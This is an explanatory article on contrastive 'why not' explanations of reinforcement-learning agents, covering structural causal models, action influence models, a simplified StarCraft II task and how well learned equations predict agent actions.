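# Contrastive "why not" explanations of reinforcement-learning agents by comparing causal chains

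## Reinforcement-learning agents and causal models: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. A trained agent usually acts well but gives no reasons for its actions. An observer may want to know why it took one action rather than another that looked just as sensible. A contrastive explanation answers by citing the differences between the two. One family of methods finds these differences by tracing each action through a causal graph to the rewards it can lead to, and reports where the two paths differ. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) developed such a method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* for agents that have no model of their surroundings. By their account, nobody had previously based explanations of these agents on a causal model.

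The method borrows from older theory in reinforcement learning, which describes an agent and its task, and in causal modeling, which describes how one thing causes another.

### What an agent learns, and what it does not

The usual formal description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, and in this literature a state is a list of values for a set of variables. A is the set of actions. T gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state s and action a. R(s, a) is the reward, a number. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a total discounted reward of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

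*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the second paper from Madumal's group, uses the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to a user. Six yes/no variables make up the state: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, where the robot is, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, and whether the robot is wet. The robot can go, buy coffee, get the umbrella or deliver the coffee. That makes 64 states and 256 state-action pairs, as *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) reports for its version of the task. In that version, the run ends once the user has coffee, and γ is 0.8, so a reward three steps away counts for 0.8³, or about half, as much as an immediate one. Transitions can involve chance. In an earlier variant, from *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013),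 a robot that leaves the office in the rain without an umbrella ends up outside and wet with probability 0.81.

A policy π is a function from states to actions, so the agent takes action π(s) in state s. The aim of learning is to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

An agent can get a policy in two broad ways. A model-based agent has the transition function T and reward function R, or learns estimates of them, and can calculate where an action would lead before taking it. A model-free agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of each action's long-run reward, directly from the rewards its own actions produced. This can work very well, but the agent has no model of how the environment responds to its actions.

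Suppose the coffee robot sets out in the rain without the umbrella, and the user asks why it did not get the umbrella first. The policy gives the robot's action in every state, which here is "go", but it omits where getting the umbrella would have led, which T describes. Some model-free agents also store an estimate of the total reward each action would bring. This estimate may be lower for getting the umbrella than for setting out at once, but it does not show which variables the umbrella would have changed along the way. Madumal and colleagues make the general point that a "why not" question is about a possible world that did not happen, and that a policy alone does not describe such a world.

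In one version of the coffee task, the policy would mislead someone asking why the agent did not get the umbrella. In an experiment in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, an agent started without some of the available actions and depended on an expert to reveal them. The expert tolerated a good-enough policy and never revealed "get umbrella", which would have added only a little reward. The agent did not get the umbrella because it did not have that action. A table of states and choices would not show this, since it looks the same whether the agent rejected the umbrella or never had the option.

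Giving the agent T and R is enough for many purposes, but it does not let the agent answer every question about alternative actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. "What if I do b?" belongs to the second layer and "what if I had acted differently?" to the third. A standard decision process, with one T and one R, covers only one layer. It can give the distribution of outcomes that b produces over many occasions, but not what b would have produced on this occasion, in this particular shower of rain. Answering that requires holding the circumstances of the occasion fixed while changing the action, which structural causal models make possible.

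### Structural causal models

Madumal's group uses the version of structural causal models from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008). Such a model describes a situation using exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values are set inside it. Each endogenous variable X has a structural equation, a function F_X that gives the value of X from the values of other variables. As with the equals sign in a programming language, the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, never the reverse.

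The equations define a graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from Y to X whenever F_X depends on Y. Halpern and Pearl mostly consider graphs without loops. In these graphs, a "context" assigns values to the exogenous variables, and solving the equations in order then gives exactly one value for every other variable.

In the coffee task rain is exogenous, since nothing the robot does affects it. The other five variables are endogenous. The example in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* spells out just one equation. Write Usr for "the user has coffee", C for "the robot has coffee" and L for "the robot is in the right place". Then

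Usr = C ∧ L

where ∧ is the logical "and": the user has coffee only if both conditions hold. The paper prints C + L, which cannot be right as arithmetic, because two ones would give a yes/no variable the value 2. Nor does it work in the notation where a plus sign means "or", since the user would then have coffee whenever the robot turned up empty-handed. The paper's own commentary requires both conditions. The same example also swaps two labels: the paper's definitions use the letter U for the exogenous variables and V for the endogenous ones, and the example assigns them the other way round. Neither slip damages the method, though a reader who checks the example against the definitions will stumble over both.

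An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. To find out what would happen if the robot had no coffee, we replace C's equation with C = 0, keep all the other equations, and solve again. Usr becomes 0, but L doesn't change because no arrow leads from C to L. A colleague handing the user a cup of coffee would be an intervention on Usr, which changes neither C nor L.

Intervening on a variable can give very different results from observing it. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic that has two treatments. Patients' ages are evenly spread on a scale from 0 to 1. The physician gives the first treatment to patients at 0.8 or above and the second to everyone else. Patients recover on the first treatment if their age is below 0.4, and on the second if it is below 0.4 − Δ, for some Δ between 0 and 0.4. With Δ = 0.1, the clinic's records show that nobody on the first treatment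 recovers, while 37.5% of those on the second do. But if everybody received the first treatment, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everybody received the second. The records mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of who received it. An agent's log can have the same problem, because it records the results of action b only in situations where the agent chose b.

Equations of this kind state general tendencies, whereas a question about an agent usually concerns one event. For single events, Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause. Their definition starts from the "but-for" test familiar from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when something else would have caused B in A's absence. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks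 at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

Halpern's simplified definition has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have occurred. The effect would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value, possibly with other variables frozen at their actual values. The cause must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. Freezing lets Suzy's throw count as a cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so if one holds "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and takes away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions allow a wider range of what-ifs, but Halpern proves that any single fact that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three versions.

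That result applies to the coffee case, in which the robot has coffee, the robot is in the right place, and the user has coffee. If the robot had no coffee, the user would have none, so C = 1 is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is L = 1. *Distal Explanations* names the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the actual cause because both are necessary. But because each is necessary, each is a cause by itself, and minimality rules out the pair. Halpern and Pearl likewise count each match as a cause when a forest burns down only if two arsonists both drop a match. The error probably comes from the informal summary of actual cause in both of the Madumal papers, which omits the minimality condition.

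In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the person asking does not know for certain and that would, if true, be an actual cause of what needs explaining. The thing to be explained is the explanandum, and the facts offered in reply are the explanans (the Madumal papers write "explanan"). In "Why did you do P?" "Because of Q", P is the explanandum and Q the explanans. Whether an explanans is good therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Madumal and colleagues set that aside and assume they have no information about the listener's knowledge.

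The coffee equation also omits actions. A robot with coffee, standing in the right place, still has to hand the coffee over. Madumal and colleagues' extension, the action influence model, links the equations to the actions that make them apply.

### The StarCraft II task

Their running example is far larger than the coffee robot but much smaller than the full game of StarCraft II, from which it takes its name. StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings, raise armies, and win by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) turned the game into a test environment for reinforcement learning. In the full game, a player typically sees only the parts of the map where it has units, and chooses among about 10⁸ possible actions. The consequences of an early choice of building may not appear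 until the armies meet, thousands of steps later. The result that matters, a win, tie or loss, comes only at the end.

Madumal and colleagues cut this down to four actions and nine state variables. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines, or attack. Supply depots raise the number of units that a player can support. Marines are foot soldiers trained in barracks, so the agent must build a barracks first. Attacking destroys the enemy's units and buildings, and the agent is rewarded for the numbers destroyed, not for winning as such. The state variables include the numbers of supply depots, barracks and allied units. In the causal graph, the number of allied units depends on the numbers of depots and barracks when the agent trains marines, and destroyed units and destroyed buildings are the final variables. Building a depot therefore brings no reward by itself and is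 valuable only for what it later makes possible.

A task this small suits the purpose because a person can keep its causal structure in mind, but results on it are not results about the full game. *Distal Explanations*, which uses the same task alongside two others, describes StarCraft II only as a simulation framework for its scenarios.

Suppose the agent has just built a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks instead. Madumal and colleagues' program replies in a single sentence that doesn't mention barracks. In substance, the reply is that building a supply depot is "more desirable" because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings. A template produces the wording, and the content comes from comparing the agent's one supply depot with the three that the causal model gives for the other case.

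## What "why A rather than B" asks for

The viewer's question about the supply depot involves two actions, one that the agent took and one that it did not. Philosophers of explanation call what happened the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil. A contrastive question has the form "why a rather than b?", where a is the fact and b is the foil. People often shorten it to "why not b?", which leaves out the fact, or to "why a?", which leaves out the foil, so whoever answers has to guess the missing part.

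The same fact can need a different answer when the foil changes. Suppose the StarCraft agent builds a supply depot when it already has two barracks and its army is close to the largest that its depots can support. One viewer expected it to build another barracks. Either building would help the agent get more marines to destroy enemy units and buildings, but it already has plenty of places to train marines and little room for more of them, so the answer for this viewer is the lack of room. Another viewer expected the agent to attack. An attack would use the current army, while a depot postpones the fight until the army is bigger, so the answer for this viewer is that the army is still too small, and the number of barracks is irrelevant.

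### The difference condition

The argument for answering only the contrast starts from the large number of causes that any event has. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which have earlier causes in turn. Lewis thinks such a causal history is at least enormous and may be infinite.

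Nobody can list all of that, so anyone who explains an event has to select causes, and some are plainly worse choices than others. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a fire that needed both oxygen and a spark. Normally only the spark explains the fire. One possible reason is that the spark was a change, while the oxygen was there all along. If so, the selection would depend on the causes themselves.

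The foil is a better guide to which cause to cite, because a cause present in both cases cannot explain the difference between them. Suppose sparks fly in two sealed chambers, one full of air and the other pumped empty. If someone asks why there was a fire in the first chamber rather than the second, the answer is the oxygen, even though it was there before the fire started. The sparks don't explain the difference because both chambers had them.

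In a 1990 essay, Lipton turned this into a rule, the difference condition. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. The cause need not be enough to produce P. In a standard example, Smith gets paresis, a late complication of syphilis that few syphilis patients develop, and Jones doesn't. Smith's syphilis made paresis possible but not likely, yet it explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis if Jones never had syphilis.

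Lewis has a similar idea, that a contrastive explanation gives what distinguishes the actual causal history from the history the alternative would have had. But suppose two restaurants each send a woman a voucher, and she goes to the first. The first restaurant's voucher would have played no part in her going to the second, so it is a difference between the two histories. It still explains her choice poorly, because she had a matching voucher for the second restaurant. Lipton's condition rules it out because the two vouchers are corresponding events. A program that explains an agent's choice by comparing the actual course of events with a simulated one is making Lewis's kind of comparison, so it can pick up differences that had nothing to do with the choice.

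The last step of the argument is that a foil usually shows what the questioner expected, and so hints at what they have misunderstood. An answer limited to the difference should therefore be shorter, easier to understand and closer to what they wanted to know. This is the weakest step, because it assumes that the questioner already understands what the two sides have in common. A viewer who doesn't know that depots limit the size of the army will learn little from hearing that the agent had too few depots.

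Tim Miller, a co-author of both Madumal papers, argues that most systems for explaining AI decisions accept contrastive questions without giving contrastive answers. They produce one full explanation of A and another of B or its absence. Together these contain the difference the user asked about, but the user has to compare them to find it, which gets harder as the explanations get longer.

### Miller's definition

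Miller used Halpern and Pearl's structural causal models to make the difference condition precise, in a definition he first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. It covers two types of question. In a "rather than" question, the foil did not happen, as in "Why did the agent build a depot rather than barracks just now?" In a "but" question, both events happened, on different occasions, as in "Why did the agent build a depot just now but barracks a minute ago?" The agent's log contains the values of the variables on both occasions for a "but" question, although identifying which of them were causes still requires a causal model. For a "rather than" question, the values for the foil have to come from an imagined intervention.

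McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, restate the "rather than" version as five conditions. A contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩. X is a set of variables, x gives their actual values, and x′ gives the values they have in the imagined case. For a fact φ and a foil ψ, the conditions are:

1. X = x is an actual cause of φ, or part of one. (This also requires that φ occurred.)
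2. ψ did not occur.
3. Under some intervention on the model, X = x′ is an actual cause of ψ, or part of one.
4. Every variable in X has a different value in x than in x′.
5. X is as large as the other conditions allow.

The words "or part of one" are there because a cause may have several parts, only some of which may be relevant to the foil. Condition 4 is the difference condition. Condition 5 prevents the explainer from leaving out a relevant difference.

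A toy version of the StarCraft agent illustrates the conditions. Let M = 1 if the agent can afford a building. Three other variables are signs that it needs room for marines more than places to train them: L = 1 if the army is near its size limit, Q = 1 if marines are waiting in the queue, and I = 1 if a barracks stands idle. If M = 0, the agent waits. If M = 1, it builds a supply depot when L + Q + I is at least 2, and barracks otherwise. Suppose all four variables equal 1. The sum is 3, so the agent builds a depot, and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks.

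M = 1 is a cause of the fact by itself, since without the money the agent would have waited. L = 1 is not a cause by itself, because changing it to 0 leaves a sum of 2 and the agent still builds the depot. But changing both L and Q to 0 leaves a sum of 1, and the agent builds barracks. So L = 1 and Q = 1 together form a cause, and each is part of it.

For the foil, a hypothetical intervention sets L, Q and I to 0. The sum is now 0, and the agent builds barracks. M = 1 is again a cause by itself. L = 0 and Q = 0 are again a cause together but not separately, because both must change back to 1 to bring the sum up to 2.

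The pair ⟨L = 1 and Q = 1, L = 0 and Q = 0⟩ therefore meets all five conditions. This means the agent built a depot rather than barracks because its army was near the limit and marines were waiting. Money is a cause on both sides, so a full explanation of either building would include it, but condition 4 removes it here because it has the same value on both sides. L alone meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth because it leaves out Q.

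The conditions allow three correct answers (L with Q, L with I, and Q with I) and give no reason to prefer any of them.

Condition 3 has a more serious gap. Money dropped out of the example only because M was a yes/no variable. Suppose instead that M is an amount, a building takes 150 minerals, and the agent has 200. Now suppose a second case in which the agent has 300 minerals and none of the three signs, and so builds barracks. Having 300 minerals is a cause of building barracks in that case, since with 100 the agent would have waited. Because 200 differs from 300, all five conditions hold, and the definition gives the absurd explanation that the agent built a depot "because it had 200 minerals rather than 300". Condition 3 requires that some intervention bring about the foil, but it doesn't stop that intervention from making unnecessary changes. A program that uses the definition has to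 add its own restriction. Madumal and colleagues calculate the values for the foil from their structural equations instead of choosing them freely.

### McAreavey and Liu's repair

As in Halpern and Pearl's account, whether a cause explains anything depends on the listener. Miller represents the listener by a set K of contexts, the situations the listener considers possible. The listener must be certain that the fact occurred and the foil did not. The pair must be a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = x holds, and it must contain nothing superfluous. The listener must not already know either side of the pair.

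Miller built these requirements on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of a non-contrastive explanation, which Halpern has since replaced. McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits the faults of the original and can make them worse. In their main example, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, and so is a dropped match if someone has spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match there was benzine around, and asks why there was a fire rather than no fire.

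Miller's definition gives four answers, none of which involves lightning. One is that nobody dropped a match, rather than somebody dropping one. Another is that there was no benzine, rather than some.

The problem comes from the original definition of plain explanation. That definition doesn't require causes to be minimal, but it does require the explanation to contain an actual cause in every situation the listener considers possible. Lightning alone fails this test because, in one of those situations, a match and benzine would have started the fire anyway. Adding the irrelevant fact "nobody dropped a match" rules out that situation, so the combination counts as an explanation. Because Miller's definition is based on differences between the two sides, the irrelevant fact can end up as the whole answer.

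McAreavey and Liu offer two replacements. One uses Halpern's later definition, under which an explanation only has to overlap with an actual cause, but must be enough to bring about the event in every situation the listener considers possible. The other uses a definition by the philosopher Borner, who objects that Halpern's version can leave listeners to work out part of the cause themselves. For example, Halpern's version accepts "a match" as an explanation of the fire, even though the listener has to deduce the benzine. Under Borner's definition, an explanation can omit part of a sufficient cause only if the listener is already certain of that part.

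| Basis of the definition | Answers to "why a fire rather than no fire?" |
|---|---|
| Original Halpern–Pearl (Miller) | no match rather than a match; a match rather than none; no benzine rather than benzine; benzine rather than none |
| Halpern's later definition | a match rather than none; lightning rather than none; fire rather than no fire |
| Borner, answers that may be true | a match rather than none; benzine rather than none |
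| Borner, answers the listener knows to be true | lightning rather than none; fire rather than no fire |

Both replacements exclude the nonsensical answers and restore lightning as an explanation. They are still imperfect because they accept the fire as an explanation of itself, though the version based on Halpern's later definition classes that answer as trivial.

McAreavey and Liu also show that all three versions follow the same procedure, which can use any definition of plain explanation. It pairs part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil under some intervention. The two parts must use the same variables with different values, and include as many such variables as possible. The quality of the contrastive answer therefore depends on the definition of plain explanation used. Their proof assumes that the listener considers no situation possible in which both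 fact and foil are true. Miller had relied on this assumption without building it into his theorem.

The assumption that A and B cannot both happen holds for an agent that takes one action at a time. If it built a depot at this step, it did not build barracks at this step. The assumption fails for Smith and Jones, since both could have got paresis. It could also fail for an agent if the viewer's foil were vaguer, such as "build barracks at some point in the next minute".

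McAreavey and Liu work only with textbook cases like the forest fire, but the fault they repair can also affect explanations of agents, as the toy depot rule shows. Suppose a viewer knows the rule and has seen the agent build a depot, but knows nothing else about the state. With the original definition in the recipe, one acceptable answer is that the army was near its limit rather than well below it, and that the barracks were all busy rather than one being idle. The second half is backwards, because under the rule an idle barracks is a reason to build a depot. The busy barracks enter the answer as the missing match did, by ruling out a backup reason.

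With Halpern's later definition, the answer is only that the army was near its limit. That is correct, but the viewer has to work out that at least one other sign must have been present. With Borner's definition, one answer is that the army was near its limit and marines were waiting. It leaves out that the agent had the money because the viewer can already infer that. Borner's version looks like the safest of the three for a learned policy, which may well have several overlapping reasons for an action.

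The choice of definition doesn't change the output of Madumal and colleagues' program, which adopts the difference condition but not the requirements about the listener. The choice would matter for a program that tracked what each viewer had already seen and tailored its answers accordingly.

### Do people ask "why not", and does the answer help?

Much of the case for contrastive answers comes from philosophy and social psychology, which Miller surveyed for AI researchers. He concluded that when people explain things to each other, they give causal answers to contrastive questions. This evidence is about ordinary conversation, so it may not apply to people watching a game-playing program.

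Madumal and colleagues also write that they chose to answer "why" and "why not" questions because a 2009 experiment found that people demand these most. That experiment, reported in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), tested how well explanations work, not how often people ask for them. A context-aware system acts on what it senses about the user's situation instead of waiting for a command. In a controlled study with more than 200 participants, the researchers showed people examples of such a system's behavior with different types of automatically generated explanation, then tested how well they understood the system.

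Explanations of why the system acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust than explanations of why it did not act in some other way, though participants given the "why not" explanations still performed adequately.

In separate work, Lim and Dey studied which questions users of context-aware applications ask. They found a wider range than the few types, including "why" and "why not", that explanation systems then supported. A later toolkit for such applications generates answers to eight types of question. Madumal and colleagues may have cited the wrong paper, but the mistake makes their choice of questions look better supported than it is. Lim and colleagues' result also suggests testing any "why not" method by a demanding standard, which is whether a viewer who asks "why not barracks?" learns more from the difference between the two actions than from a plain explanation of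 why the agent built the depot.

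## How an agent's actions are put into a causal graph

An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each variable. This is awkward for an agent with several actions, because a variable's causes can change with the action. In the StarCraft task, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army when the agent trains marines, but have no direct effect on anything when it attacks. Madumal and colleagues' action influence model therefore ties every arrow in the graph to an action and gives a variable a separate equation for each action that affects it.

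### The action influence model

Formally, the model consists of a signature (U, V, R, A) and a set F of structural equations. U and V are the sets of exogenous and endogenous variables. R gives the values each variable can take and is unrelated to the reward function, which is also written R. A is the set of the agent's actions, the only item that an ordinary structural causal model lacks. For a variable X and an action a that influences it, the function F_{X.a} gives the value of X when the agent takes a.

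In the graph, an arrow from Y to X labelled a means that Y affects X when the agent takes action a. X is called the head node of a, and it is the variable that a changes first. The reward nodes are the variables with no outgoing arrows.

This definition of a reward node depends only on the shape of the graph, so whoever draws the graph has to end it at exactly the variables that earn reward. Suppose someone draws the coffee robot's graph with an arrow from "robot has umbrella" to "robot is wet" and no arrow out of "robot is wet". The definition then counts "robot is wet" as a reward variable, and a template like the one for the supply depot would produce an explanation that the robot's goal is to get wetter. The definition also misses any variable that earns reward but affects something else, because that variable has an outgoing arrow.

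An action influence model can also be viewed as a set of ordinary causal models, one per action. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) describe it this way in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, using the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The state variables are the cleaner's position and whether each square is clean, and the cleaner can move left, move right or suck. A single graph for this world would include the action as another node, whereas the action influence model has a separate graph for each action. The graph for sucking has arrows from the cleaner's position to the cleanliness of each square, because the position affects which square becomes clean. The graph for moving left omits these arrows because the cleaner's position then has no effect on the dirt.

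### The StarCraft graph

The StarCraft graph has twelve arrows connecting nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the enemy's location; the number, health and location of the agent's own units; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

| Action | Arrows with its label | What its equations calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | workers → depots | depots from workers |
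| Build barracks | workers → barracks | barracks from workers |
| Train marines | depots → own units; barracks → own units | own units from depots and barracks |
| Attack | eight arrows | destroyed units and destroyed buildings |

Eight arrows are just enough to connect the number, health and location of the agent's units and the enemy's location to both kinds of destruction. With the arrows placed this way, the whole graph needs only five equations. Yu and colleagues instead count one equation for each pair of an action and a variable, which gives 36 for 4 actions and 9 variables. The other 31 would be trivial because, in the graph, the action doesn't affect the variable. One of them covers the effect of attacking on the agent's own army. In the game, the attacker usually loses some marines in a battle, but the graph includes only what an attack gains.

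The equation for training marines has the form

own units = F(depots, barracks)

and applies only when the agent trains marines. Madumal and colleagues don't print the fitted version, but a linear one might be

own units = 2 + 8 × depots + 6 × barracks

With one depot and two barracks, this gives 2 + 8 + 12 = 22 units.

A structural equation never calculates a variable from itself, so the current number of units does not appear on the right-hand side. In the game, training a marine adds one unit to the agent's existing army, but the equation gives the army size that usually goes with a given number of buildings. Later designs, such as the one in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), avoid this by drawing arrows from the variables at one time step to the variables at the next, so a variable can depend on its own previous value without creating a loop. *Outcome-Aware Agents* also uses a single equation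 per variable, and an action sets some of the variables to chosen values.

### Tracing an action to its rewards

Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot. The program finds the causal chain with a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before it tries another:

1. Find the arrow with the label "build supply depot". It runs from workers to depots, so the number of depots is the head node.
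2. Follow an arrow out of the head node. The only one leads to the number of own units.
3. Follow an arrow from there to destroyed units. No arrow leaves this variable, so it is a reward node and the path ends.
4. Go back to the last variable that still has an unused arrow, which is the number of own units, and follow that arrow to destroyed buildings. This is also a reward node.
5. Stop, since no unused arrows remain.

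The chain runs from depots to own units, and then to the two reward nodes, destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The search for "build barracks" starts at barracks and also goes through own units to the reward nodes. For "train marines", it starts at own units and goes directly to the reward nodes.

A complete explanation lists every variable on the chain with its value, sorted into head node, intermediate nodes and reward nodes. In Madumal and colleagues' example the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The complete explanation of building a depot is therefore:

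- head node: depots = 1
- intermediate node: own units = 22
- reward nodes: destroyed units = 10, destroyed buildings = 7

Workers and barracks are missing because no path leads to them from the number of depots.

These values describe the present state. The agent destroyed the 10 units and 7 buildings earlier, so the new depot did not contribute to that. The program reads the numbers from the game and the path from the graph, and needs the equations only for "why not" questions.

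The "complete" explanation is also not fully complete, because it lists the variables along the path but omits the later actions that connect them. The arrow from depots to own units is labeled "train marines", and the arrows after it are labeled "attack", so a depot leads to destroyed buildings only if the agent goes on to do both.

Attacking is the hardest action for this procedure to explain. Its arrows lead directly to destroyed units and destroyed buildings, so these are both head nodes and reward nodes. The complete explanation therefore consists only of the numbers of units and buildings destroyed. Someone who asks why the agent attacked now, and not a minute ago, probably wants to hear about the size and health of the army or where the enemy was. The graph includes these as causes of a successful attack, but the explanation omits them because they come before the head nodes and the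 search only moves forward.

### Learning the equations

The program learns the equations, but someone has to supply the graph's arrows in advance. Madumal (2020) acknowledges this requirement in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists it as a shortcoming of the approach.

The program learns the equations while the agent trains. At every time step, it stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It draws random batches of these records and uses each record to update only the equations for that record's action. For example, a record in which the agent built a depot is used to update the equation that calculates the number of depots from the number of workers.

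Each update is a step of ordinary regression, which adjusts an equation to bring its predictions closer to the data. The invented equation above predicts 22 units from one depot and two barracks. Suppose a stored record shows 24 units after the agent trained marines in that situation. The prediction was 2 too low, so the program raises each coefficient in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplies. With a step size of 0.01, the constant rises from 2 to 2.02, the coefficient for depots from 8 to 8.02, and the coefficient for barracks, whose input was 2, from 6 to 6.04. The prediction is now 22.12. Thousands of such steps bring the equation close to the average pattern in the records.

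Madumal and colleagues' program has less to learn than a model-based agent, because it fits only the relationships in the graph and the result only has to be good enough to explain single decisions. The program can use any regression method. The researchers tried linear regression, decision trees (which split the data by a series of yes/no tests) and a small neural network.

Sorting the records by action brings back the problem with the clinic's records, since the equation for depots is fitted only to moments when the agent chose to build a depot. The records show how many depots this agent tended to have just after building one, when it had 12 workers. No rule of StarCraft fixes that number, so the equation is likely to combine the workings of the game with the agent's habits. That should help in predicting what the agent will do, but it is a drawback in answering a "why not" question, which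 requires saying what would have happened if the agent had acted against its habits.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested the learned equations on task prediction, in which a program has to predict what the agent will do next. They reasoned that a model that cannot predict the agent's actions will not help a person either.

For each equation, the algorithm uses the current state to calculate the absolute difference between the variable's predicted next value and its current value. It then returns the action that belongs to the equation with the largest difference.

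Suppose that, in the example state, the equations predict 3 depots, 2 barracks, 22 own units, 11 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings. The agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The gaps are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The largest is for depots, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will build a depot.

This assumes that the agent tries to follow the best possible policy and will take the action that does most to correct the state toward it. A large gap is a sign that something is far from where it should be. Madumal and colleagues call this an approximation, and it is a rough one. The algorithm as published compares raw numbers, so four missing marines outweigh two missing depots even if the depots matter more. It also ignores the sign of the gap, so if the equation predicts three depots, having five counts as much in favor of building another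 as having one. The algorithm does not consider the size of the reward that each action would lead to.

The agents were not necessarily optimal either. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which reports the same accuracies, each agent trained only until it reached the reward at which the task counts as solved.

The test covered StarCraft and five standard benchmark tasks, each with a different learning algorithm. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. In Taxi it picks up and delivers a passenger, in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, and in BipedalWalker it makes a two-legged robot walk. The accuracies in the table are averages over 100 episodes after training. The guessing column is 100% divided by the number of actions.

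| Task | Variables / actions | Guessing (%) | Linear (%) | Tree (%) | Network (%) | Training time in seconds (linear / tree / network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 50 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.03 |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 33 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 0.020 / 0.037 / 0.32 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 17 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.49 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 25 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 0.002 / 0.002 / 0.33 |
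| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | – | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 0.010 / 0.015 / 0.41 |
| StarCraft | 9 / 4 | 25 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 0.144 / 0.025 / 3.33 |

The more complicated methods gained little over linear regression. The neural network beat it by 2.2 percentage points in CartPole and 3.7 in LunarLander, and did slightly worse in the other four tasks. The neural network also took the longest to train in every task. In StarCraft it took only 3.33 seconds, but that was about 23 times as long as linear regression. The decision tree came out ahead only in Taxi. This may be because some of Taxi's variables are labels, such as the stop where the passenger is waiting, and a straight line fitted to arbitrary label numbers means little.

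### How much the scores are worth

The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the accuracy reasonable and the training time negligible. Yu and colleagues, who want a model that can train an agent, describe this one as low-accuracy and unusable for that purpose. Training requires more accuracy than explaining a single decision, because an agent that learns from a model's predictions has to chain many of them together, and the errors build up.

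Every score reported with a random-guessing rate is well above that rate, but random guessing is a weak baseline. A better comparison would be a program that always names the agent's most frequent action. If the StarCraft agent attacked at nine steps out of ten, such a program would score 90% without any causal model. Madumal and colleagues don't report how often each action occurred, so it is hard to judge the StarCraft score of 94.7%. They attribute it to the game's clear causal structure. That's plausible, but it rests on a single task, which they had simplified. They also acknowledge the strong assumption that the relationships in this task are linear.

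A more basic problem is that the test and the explanations use different parts of the model. The algorithm evaluates each equation separately, whereas an explanation consists of a path to a reward. If someone deleted the arrow from own units to destroyed buildings, the equation for depots would make the same predictions as before. But the explanation for building a depot would no longer include destroyed buildings, so the program would describe the agent's aim differently. Accurate predictions about depots are therefore not evidence for either explanation.

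An accurate prediction does not show that an arrow in the graph represents a real cause. The numbers of workers and depots both increase during a game, so one would predict the other fairly well even if workers had no part in building depots. Elapsed game time would probably predict the number of depots just as well.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the equations for MountainCar may describe the car's movements well even if the largest-gap rule predicts the agent's next action poorly. An explanation from those equations could still correctly describe what an action leads to, though, as *Distal Explanations* concedes, it would not explain why the agent chose that action. The test is mainly useful as a rough check that the learned equations are related to the agent's behavior.

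### Why continuous actions fail

BipedalWalker has the lowest scores. Madumal and colleagues say this is because its actions are continuous, and their model cannot handle those accurately. The table lists four actions for this task, one for each motor in the hips and knees. At every step the agent sets all four motors, each to any value within a range.

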